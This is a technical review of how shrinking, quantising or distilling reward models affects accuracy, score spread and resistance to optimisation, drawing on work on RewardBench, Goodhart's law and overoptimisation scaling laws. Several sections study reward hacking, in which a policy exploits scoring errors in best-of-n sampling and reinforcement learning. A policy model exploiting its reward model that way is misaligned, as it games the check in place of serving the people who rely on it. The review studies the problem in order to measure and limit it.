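# Compressed, Quantised and Small Reward Models: Effects on Accuracy, Robustness and Safety

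## Reward models, what they cost to run, and how they are made cheaper

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, a single number meant to reflect how good the answer is. Language model developers use these scores when no program can check an answer, for example to judge which of two explanations is clearer or whether a refusal was appropriate. The language model that writes the answers is called the policy, and developers train it or filter its answers to get higher scores. Errors in the scores can therefore affect the policy's behaviour. Running a reward model also takes memory and computing time, and developers can reduce both by using a smaller network, storing its numbers in fewer bits, or removing parts of it.

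### From a language model to a scorer

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, it computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state, which its last layer normally uses to predict the next token. To turn a language model into a reward model, developers usually attach a small linear layer, called the scalar head, to the hidden state at the last token of the answer (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a score. If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has about 4,096 weights, while the network underneath has billions, so nearly all the computation needed for a score goes into running the language model over the text.

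The training data are pairs. An annotator sees a prompt x with two answers and picks the better one, y_w; the other is y_l. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the annotator picks y_w. That probability is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

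−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over all pairs. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference, or margin, is 1.5, the predicted probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the network has the two scores the wrong way round, the margin is −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The wrongly ordered pair also pulls on the weights about four and a half times as hard, because the slope of the loss shrinks as the margin grows.

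The formula uses only the margin between two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. A single score therefore has no meaning without the score of another answer to the same prompt. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model, reports the scores one reward model gave to several public preference datasets. The answers people preferred averaged −4.23 in one dataset, while the rejected answers averaged 12.08 in another.

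Some reward models for reasoning tasks estimate at every token whether the solution will be correct, or grade it step by step. Scalar Bradley–Terry models are still the standard in training from human preferences, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026).

### What developers do with the scores

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The standard set-up subtracts a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting one. In the last stage of *Rufus-Air*, a recent example, the developers trained the policy on 75,815 prompts against an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. The policy's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2,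 which another language model grades, rose from 38.56% to 52.97%. The developers put this stage last to give the policy less time to learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a failure known as overoptimisation.

In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt and the system returns the highest-scoring one, without changing the policy's weights. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional answer helps less than the one before. Rejection sampling selects answers to training prompts in the same way, often from 10 to 30 per prompt, and then fine-tunes the policy on the selected answers. In data filtering, developers score existing or machine-written examples and train only on the better ones.

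Run-time screening places a scoring network between a deployed model and its users to stop harmful exchanges. Most of these networks are safety classifiers, which learn from examples of harmful and harmless text rather than from preference pairs, so findings about them apply to reward models only by analogy. But the architecture can be nearly the same. The output classifier in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) generates no text and has a value head, which is another name for a scalar head.

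A judge is a language model prompted with grading instructions, the question and one or more answers. It writes an explanation followed by a verdict. A scalar reward model needs one pass over the text, whereas a judge needs that pass and then another for every token it writes. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) gathers published comparisons of the two. In the comparison with the smallest gap, a judge took 92.5 seconds per thousand samples and a scalar model took 18.7, about a fifth as long. In the one with the largest, a judge wrote some 1,100 tokens where the scalar model needed the equivalent of one. *RLBFF* (2025), which trained both kinds, reports a gap of about two orders of magnitude.

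### The arithmetic for an 8-billion-parameter model

The weights of an 8-billion-parameter reward model take up 16 GB at 16 bits (2 bytes) per weight and 8 GB at 8 bits. NVIDIA gives the same two figures as the minimum GPU memory for the chat model Llama 3 8B. At 4 bits, the weights alone take up 4 GB, but 4 bits can represent only 16 values, so practical formats also store a scale factor for each small group of weights. NVFP4, a format for NVIDIA's chips, uses one 8-bit scale factor for every 16 weights, which adds half a bit per weight, or about 0.5 GB for this model. Some layers may also stay at full precision. The conversion in *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026), for example, leaves the embeddings, normalisation layers and output head unchanged.

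Intermediate results need room too. Lenovo Press' *Lenovo LLM Sizing Guide* allows 20% for this, which gives the last column below.

| Bits per parameter | Bytes per parameter | Weights | With 20% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 16 GB | 19.2 GB |
| 8 | 1 | 8 GB | 9.6 GB |
| 4, before scale factors | 0.5 | 4 GB | 4.8 GB |

As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter per token, one multiplication and one addition, so the 8-billion-parameter model performs about 16 billion operations per token. Scoring an 800-token answer to a 200-token prompt takes 16 trillion operations. Best-of-16 scores sixteen answers per user query, which takes 256 trillion operations, or about 208 trillion if the system processes the shared prompt once and reuses the result.

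The policy also generates those sixteen answers. If it too has 8 billion parameters, generating them takes roughly as many operations as scoring them, so the reward model accounts for about half of the arithmetic. With a 70-billion-parameter policy, the reward model's share falls to about a tenth. Its share of elapsed time is smaller still, because it reads all the tokens of a finished answer in parallel, while the policy must produce them one at a time and wait at each step for its weights to load from memory.

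Storing the weights in fewer bits saves time only to the extent that the chip has less data to move or can do low-precision arithmetic faster, because the number of operations stays the same. Speed can improve less than memory use. The published figures for *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, an 8-bit version of a chat model, are about half the memory and 1.5 times the speed.

### When the scoring bill matters

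Scoring answers usually takes a small share of the time spent on reinforcement learning. In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) timed the training of a 14-billion-parameter policy with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. Writing the answers took 66–72% of the time, updating the weights 21–23%, and computing rewards 5–13%. In the runs where a 7-billion-parameter judge supplied the rewards, computing them took 7% of the time, so a faster judge could have shortened training by at most 7%.

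In other measurements, the share of time spent on generation varies widely, mostly with answer length. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on ordinary production traffic and 58% on a variant with long reasoning. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports 65–72%, and *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84–91% with a 16,000-token limit and over 95% with a limit of 32,000 or more. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) describes the scoring time as negligible for a scalar reward model, which never generates text. Most of these runs trained policies to reason at length. Scoring would take a larger share of the time with a policy that gives short chat answers.

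*Think Twice* (2025) argues that developers should use more compute on the reward, because noisy scores from a fast, less accurate model can destabilise training, and because modern systems can compute rewards while other work goes on. This is a serious objection to compressing a reward model used only in training. The main reason to compress one anyway is to save memory. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, uses four large networks (the policy, a frozen copy of it, a value network that predicts future reward, and the reward model), and saving 8 GB on one of them leaves room for longer answers or larger batches.

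Judges can also become a bottleneck when they have to grade many attempts. *Rufus-Air* used a 32-billion-parameter judge in its web-search stage because the judge had to grade 512 attempts per training step, and kept a stronger judge for the final evaluation. Gao and colleagues found that once they had sped up generation, reward computation took up a more noticeable share of the remaining time.

Running costs matter more when the scorer is used after training. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) contrasts the one-time cost of using a large reward model in RLHF, which is spread over every later use of the policy, with the recurring cost of routing requests between models, filtering synthetic data or supervising a model as it answers. Best-of-n and run-time screening also have recurring costs. *Constitutional Classifiers* estimated the overhead of its screening by sampling 1,000 exchanges from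 the traffic of the chatbot Claude and counting the tokens that each classifier would read and write. Delay matters too. The safety classifiers in *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) took 0.019 seconds on average without written reasoning. Unrestricted reasoning increased that time by 170.7%, and limiting the reasoning to one sentence reduced the increase to 34.9%.

### Five ways to save

- Developers can build the reward model on a smaller base network. Pan trained scorers with 150 million and 400 million parameters, and at 16 bits the weights of the larger one fill only 0.8 GB.
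- They can put a light head on the policy's own hidden states, which the policy computes anyway while it writes. The head that Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) present in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* gives each token a score and a weight and takes the weighted average. On an 8-billion-parameter policy it has about 270,000 parameters, where the ordinary reward models in their comparison have 7 to 13 billion. A similar linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on a 27-billion-parameter model, needs some 377,000 operations per token, about one forty-thousandth of the 16 billion worked out above.
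- Quantisation stores or computes the network's numbers in fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16. Post-training quantisation converts a finished model without retraining it; quantisation-aware training fine-tunes the model while simulating the rounding to come.
- Pruning removes layers, neurons or single weights from a trained network, often with some further training to repair the damage.
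- Distillation trains a small student network to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher. For a reward model those outputs are scores, so the student can learn from answers that no person has labelled.

Developers can combine them, for instance by distilling a large reward model into a small one and then quantising the student.

### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Developers usually check whether a cheaper reward model still works by testing it on a benchmark first. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* because annotators disagreed so often on the older test sets that no model could be expected to match their choices more than 60–70% of the time. Each RewardBench item is a prompt with a chosen and a rejected answer, and many pairs differ in a checkable way, such as a bug in a program. The items cover easy chat, hard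 chat (trick questions and answers that look good but miss the instruction), safety and reasoning. The older test sets also count towards the score, at half weight. The safety items include dangerous requests, for which the refusal should score higher, and 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words, for which the helpful answer should score higher.

The result is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score. Guessing yields 50%, and recent models score near the top of the scale. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) lists 93.4 for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and 93.7 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and warns that the benchmark, though the most widely used, has known biases. Differences this small make the effects of compression hard to see.

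*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users, in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on the question) and ties. In most domains, the reward model must give its highest score to the one correct answer among four, so guessing yields 25%. The ties domain contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if every right answer outscores every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is wider than the spread among the right ones. The ties domain is therefore one of the few benchmark tests to measure the gaps between scores as well as their order.

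Reward models score about 20 points lower on the new version of the test than on the old one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a prompted judge, led the published ranking with 77.2, just ahead of a 27-billion-parameter scalar reward model with 76.7, although Lambert writes that judges tend to trail on such tests.

Malik and colleagues also tested whether benchmark scores predict how well reward models perform in use. When 113 reward models each picked the best of 16 answers on seven standard tests, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks. The link was weaker in reinforcement learning. Of 17 reward models used to train policies with PPO, those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good policies, provided that the reward model and the policy came from the same family of base models and that the training prompts matched. When the families differed,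 the policy often failed to improve even if the reward model ranked near the top. A developer who swaps in a smaller reward model from another family could therefore see a larger drop in policy quality than the benchmark scores suggest.

Both benchmarks also use pre-existing answers, whereas a policy in training keeps producing new ones and moves towards those that score highest, including any that the reward model scores too high. A cheaper reward model might therefore lose half a point of accuracy without affecting the policy, or keep its accuracy but make new mistakes that the policy can exploit. How does each of the five savings affect the trained policy?

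## Accuracy, score margins and resistance to optimisation

A compressed, quantised or small reward model can lose any one of four properties while keeping the other three, and common benchmarks mostly measure only pairwise accuracy. The distinction between proxy and gold reward helps explain why the other three properties matter. The proxy reward is the score that training or selection increases. The gold reward is the better standard that the proxy stands in for, such as careful human judgement. Human judgement is expensive, so most experiments use a stronger reward model as the gold standard.

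### Four properties that can fail separately

Compression can lower a reward model's pairwise accuracy without making a policy trained on it much worse. Suppose a tenth of the pairs in a test contain answers of almost equal quality, and the original reward model ranks all of them correctly by tiny margins. If compression reverses half of these pairs, accuracy drops by five percentage points. A policy trained on the new scores loses almost nothing, because the two answers in each reversed pair are almost equally good.

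Compression can also shrink margins, for example by moving very high and very low scores towards the middle of the scale. An excellent answer and a terrible one that used to differ by 6 might then differ by 2. The order of the answers stays the same, and a policy whose answers all score in the middle of the scale gets the same scores as before. But the Bradley–Terry probability that an annotator picks the excellent answer over the terrible one falls from 99.8% to 88%, and a data filter that keeps only pairs with a margin above 3 now discards this pair.

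The spread is the standard deviation of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's answers to the same prompt. Benchmark answers come from many different models, so a reward model can separate them by wide margins and still score eight answers from one policy between 1.00 and 1.01. If it ranks those eight correctly, best-of-n still picks the best one, but reinforcement learning gets a very weak signal.

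Resistance to optimisation is how much selection or training can be done using a reward model's scores before the gold reward starts to fall. A reward model that badly overrates one rare kind of answer can lose this resistance without any visible change in the other three properties.

### A rare error and a common one

Suppose the quality of a policy's answers to a prompt is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reward model A makes a random error on every answer, with a standard deviation of 0.325, and ranks 90% of random pairs correctly. Reward model B's random errors are slightly smaller (0.319), but it scores the worst 0.1% of answers above all the others. Only about one random pair in 500 contains such an answer, so this mistake lowers B's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. B's smaller random errors offset that loss, so its accuracy is also 90%. On a test of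 2,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 0.7 points, so a developer could easily miss a 0.2-point loss even if nothing offset it.

Best-of-n with model B returns an overrated answer whenever the n samples include one. If a share p of the policy's answers are overrated, the chance of this is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Samples (n) | Chance that B picks an overrated answer | Average quality of A's pick | Average quality of B's pick |
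|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 1.68 | 1.60 |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.23 | 1.89 |
| 256 | 22.6% | 2.69 | 1.32 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.08 | −1.00 |

With 16 samples, the two models are almost equally useful. With 1,000 samples, the answers B selects are worse on average than a randomly chosen answer, even though their scores keep rising as the number of samples grows.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the gold reward in best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. A developer who can measure gold quality at a few values of n can therefore look for a single peak, which for model B lies at about 65 samples.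 In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) defend the method on similar grounds, because with a well-chosen n it achieves the best possible win rate under minimal conditions on the policy and the reward model. They add that it is still vulnerable to reward hacking and propose a variant that provably removes the problem.

It is less clear whether reinforcement learning would find B's mistake. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved for a simplified policy that wrongly scored answers hardly affect training if they are improbable enough at the start. But the required probability shrinks exponentially with training time. The bound is about 1 in 440,000 for feature vectors of length 1, the largest possible scoring error, one unit of training time and a 5% tolerance. An answer with a starting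 probability of 1 in 1,000 might still do no harm, but the theorem does not guarantee it. Answers also share features, so training that rewards a trait in common answers can make rare answers with the same trait more likely.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

Models A and B illustrate two ways a measure can fail when it is optimised. The general principle is Goodhart's law, which originated in the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 writing on British monetary policy and is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which this happens.

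In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors. Model A has only this problem.

In the extremal form, selection moves into a region where the relation between score and quality no longer holds. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Manheim and Garrabrant write that this can happen when a proxy leaves out part of the true relationship because someone preferred a simpler measure. A small reward model could fail in this way.

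The causal form arises when a policy changes something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. For example, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. The adversarial form requires another agent with its own goals to manipulate the measure. Gao and colleagues thought that the GPT-3-series models in their experiments were too weak to do this, and warned that their results might not hold for more capable models.

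The regressional form has an exact formula. Write the proxy reward as X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z an independent error. If both follow bell curves, then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance and both gains are measured from the average answer. The fraction is the slope of the line that best predicts gold reward from proxy reward. With Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, it is 0.8, so an answer that scores 2 above average is on average 1.6 better. If compression adds independent noise that doubles the error variance to 0.5, the fraction falls to 0.67 and the expected gain to 1.33. The loss in best-of-16 is smaller, from 1.58 to 1.44, because noisier scores also spread more widely and the winning score is higher.

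This form alone cannot make the gold reward fall. The fraction is always positive and does not depend on how high the score already is, so every further point of proxy reward raises the expected gold reward by the same amount. More noise makes that amount smaller but never negative. Gao and colleagues still saw gold reward rise and then fall as they optimised against their reward models, and they attributed most of the fall to the extremal form.

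### Errors with heavy tails

The formula assumes that very large errors are practically impossible. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the case where they are rare but possible. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed, like a bell curve.

Developers usually rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from bad scores, but Kwa and colleagues proved that it can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose a policy gives a total probability of 1/t to answers whose scores are too high by more than t, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by about 1, because it gains t with probability 1/t. If those answers originally had probability P, the KL divergence from the original policy is roughly (1/t) × log(1/(tP)).

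With a heavy tail such as P = 1/t³, the KL divergence is about 0.09 at t = 100 and 0.014 at t = 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero as t grows. With a light tail such as P = e^−t, it stays close to 1 however large t becomes. So under heavy tails, a policy can reach any proxy reward with almost no KL divergence, while nearly all its answers stay the same and the gold reward does not improve. The proof shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on the algorithm.

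If errors are instead light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the gold reward without bound. The outcome depends on the errors' tails in the same way if one keeps only answers that score above a threshold and raises that threshold. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality does, score and quality are negatively correlated among the top scores.

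Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, and searched for token sequences with extreme scores. The scores looked light-tailed overall, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. The search found nothing dangerous either. A policy that produced the best sequence found 1% of the time would increase KL divergence by more than 13 and reward by less than 0.03.

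This is only partly reassuring, because Kwa and colleagues tested uncompressed models and inferred the tails of the errors from those of the scores. The favourable theorem also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which they think is false in practice. They give a counterexample in which answers of middling quality have widely varying errors and all other answers have none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores go to middling answers with large positive errors, so strong selection yields only average quality. A compressed reward model could have this problem if compression made it noisy on only one kind of answer.

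### Spread and the speed of learning

Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of answers that score above the policy's average and lower the probability of those that score below it. If all the likely answers have nearly the same score, these adjustments are close to zero.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance (the square of the spread) raised to the power −1/3. If compression cuts the variance to an eighth of its original value, this minimum time doubles. They also proved that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided the inaccurate model gives a high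 enough score to some good answer.

The researchers used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, with an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five reward models on preference pairs labelled by ArmoRM, each with a different mix of pairs from the policy itself and from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale, so a change of units could not explain the results.

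| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on dataset answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the squeezed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training with less accurate models. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, which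 included a perfectly accurate model built to give a poor training signal.

A wide spread of scores does not make up for low accuracy. When Razin and colleagues compared four public reward models, the one with the lowest RewardBench score (65.4) produced the highest variance and the fastest rise in proxy reward, but the gold reward did not rise with it. With longer training, gains from inaccurate reward models also levelled off sooner, and these models sometimes made the policy worse. A developer compressing a reward model would do well to measure the spread on answers from the policy it will train, because the same reward model can separate one policy's answers well and another's badly.

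### Does a more accurate reward model train a better policy?

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) was an early challenge to this assumption. Chen and colleagues trained three sizes of T5, an older family of language models, to give long answers to factual questions. The reward models, built on Longformer, each judged relevance, factuality or completeness. The researchers varied the reward models' accuracy by stopping training at different points, which gave ranges of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness. On all three tasks, the best policies came from reward models of moderate accuracy.

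The experiment is weak evidence for a general paradox. Three other reward models graded the policies, and their accuracy was only about 70–78%, close to that of the best models under test, so the differences between policies may partly reflect the graders' mistakes. Accuracy also varied together with training time, so either could have caused the result. Reward variance does not fully explain the result either, because the most successful reward model gave more varied scores than the most accurate one for relevance but less varied scores for factuality.

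Later work gives better reasons to doubt the inference because it tests the assumptions behind it. One assumption is that the test pairs resemble the answers the policy generates. Of the five reward models trained in Razin and colleagues' experiment, the one trained on no answers from the policy performed best on dataset answers and worst on the policy's own. Models with this profile were poor at training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

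Accuracy also gives every misranked pair the same weight, but Shang and colleagues showed that some mistakes help training. In one simulation, the best answer had a gold reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. When the mediocre answer was much more likely at the start of training, a policy trained on the correct scores got stuck on it for a long time. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer −1, the policy moved straight to the best answer.

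They then trained four small language models with 13 reward models each. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that ignores a misranking if the worse answers score below the policy's average, since training is unlikely to make such answers more common. The adjusted version usually predicted the gain in gold reward better, but its correlation was below 0.4 and sometimes negative.

Ranking answers correctly is enough for best-of-n, because a perfectly accurate reward model always picks the best answer. This is consistent with Malik and colleagues' finding of a strong link between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results. The squeezed reward model shows that correct ranking is not enough for reinforcement learning.

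The ranking must also stay correct while the policy changes. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with each of two judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one point on each of three benchmarks. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the larger judge collapsed while the other kept improving. The larger judge had more often reached the right verdict for a bad reason, such as preferring a sympathetic reply because of its bullet points. On one benchmark, it gave bad reasons for 59% of its correct verdicts, against 40% for the smaller judge.

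Across the judges that Lai and colleagues used for training, accuracy correlated with policy quality at only 0.22–0.38, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score that also required a sound reason correlated at 0.92–0.96. There were few judges, and another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, graded the reasons, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Developers cannot use the stricter score on a scalar reward model, because it gives no reasons.

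Scalar reward models can diverge in the same way. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model built on the same 3-billion-parameter network performed similarly in best-of-n, but policies trained with two of them quickly deteriorated under PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked reward-model quality overall, but a higher-scoring model did not always produce a better policy. It gave more weight to how easily a policy could exploit the reward model than to its score.

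Gao and colleagues, however, found weak support in their best-of-1,000 results for the hypothesis that two reward models with the same validation loss (the training loss measured on unseen pairs) resist optimisation equally well, whatever their size and amount of training data. If it holds, researchers can learn a good deal about robustness from a static test, at least among reward models trained in the same way. But the models in the study differed only in size and data, and errors from rounding or from removing layers may follow a different pattern.

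## Training against smaller and weaker judges

Research on how a reward model's size affects the policy goes back to 2022, when Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a reward model's resistance to optimisation changes with its number of parameters.

### The OpenAI experiment

All the models came from the GPT-3 series. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of answers, and a 6-billion-parameter gold model, standing in for human annotators, labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the 100,000 comparisons and used the other 10,000 to measure validation loss. They left out two even smaller proxies, which ranked pairs hardly better than chance.

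They then optimised the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty. They scored the results with the gold model, which they did not use for the optimisation. They measured how far the policy had moved as d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 samples gives a KL divergence of 5.9 and a d of 2.4.

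With both methods the gold reward rose and then fell. One riddle in the test asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Choosing among 10 answers, a proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge". Choosing among 100, it picked a description of a tornado full of sharp debris, which the gold model scored below the policy's average. Single prompts are erratic (with 30,000 answers, the same proxy picked a passable one about potholes), but averages over many prompts followed two simple curves:

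best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold reward relative to the starting policy. The coefficient α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimisation reduces that gain. Gao and colleagues linked β mainly to the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

These formulas came from trial and error, not from a theory. The best-of-n formula was chosen from results up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula cannot be right very close to the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

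In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with the proxy's size, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted proxies of every size, and only β changed, falling as the proxies grew. Early in training, a policy therefore learns about as much from a small reward model as from a large one. The difference appears later, so a developer who compares two reward models in a short trial run could miss it.

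### Where the gold reward peaks

The peak lies where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α / 2β

For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1)

The values below are illustrative and use α = 1 throughout. The two methods have separate coefficients in practice, so the meaningful comparison is between the two rows for each method.

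| Method | β | d at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.35 | 1.43 | 2.0 (about 20 samples) | 0.71 |
| Best-of-n | 0.30 | 1.67 | 2.8 (about 43 samples) | 0.83 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.35 | 6.4 | 41 | 2.24 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.30 | 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 |

Lowering β by a seventh moves the best-of-n peak out by 17% and the reinforcement-learning peak by 61%, because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the reinforcement-learning peak. For the same reason, if a cheaper reward model has a higher β, a developer's old stopping point can be much too late. If the original model has β = 0.30 and the developer stops training at d = 10.3, the gold reward is 3.09. With a cheaper model that has β = 0.35, stopping at the same point gives 1.89, while stopping at d = 6.4 would give 2.24. At d = 1, the two models give the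 same gold reward.

KL divergences are comparable only within one optimisation method. Reinforcement learning had a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n at the same gold reward, partly because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the gold reward nor the proxy reward. In these experiments, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their settings.

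### More labels and repeated retraining

Reward models of every size performed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. With more data they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons did. There is also weak evidence that proxy reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. Together, these results suggest that a developer could compensate for a smaller reward model by training it on more comparisons.

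The exchange rate is probably poor. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192. At all three sizes this peak grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. (For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted almost as well.)

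They also proved, for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the gain in gold reward can never exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold rewards, K the KL divergence and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, however large the reward model. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 lifts the ceiling from 3.8σ to 5.2σ, a gain of 37% for 500 times as many labels.

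Developers can also collect fresh labels during training and fit a new reward model to the policy's current answers. Suppose they do this in k rounds, each of which moves the policy a distance of d/k. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Training in k rounds adds βd log k to the gold reward from a single round. With α = 1, β = 0.35 and d = 6.4, three rounds give 4.7 instead of 2.24. Because the gain is proportional to β, the formula implies that retraining helps most with small reward models, which have the largest β. The formula also predicts that reward grows without limit as k increases, so it must fail at some point, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), the first experimental test, found that overoptimisation shrank from round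 to round, but that the improvements began to level off after three rounds. The most robust variant restarted each round from the original policy, which left less room for optimisation.

### Small process reward models in mathematics

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built such models on Llama networks with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. To label a step, they had a language model complete the solution 16 times from that point and gave the step a higher score the more often the completions reached the right answer. For best-of-n selection, they used the score of each solution's lowest-scoring step as its overall score.

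The table shows the percentage of 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset for which the selected solution was correct. The 7-billion-parameter policy solved 29.4% with one attempt at each.

| Samples (n) | 1B reward model | 3B reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.3 | 35.6 |
| 8 | 34.2 | 37.7 |
| 16 | 37.0 | 38.9 |
| 32 | 36.4 | 40.8 |
| 64 | 36.3 | 41.9 |

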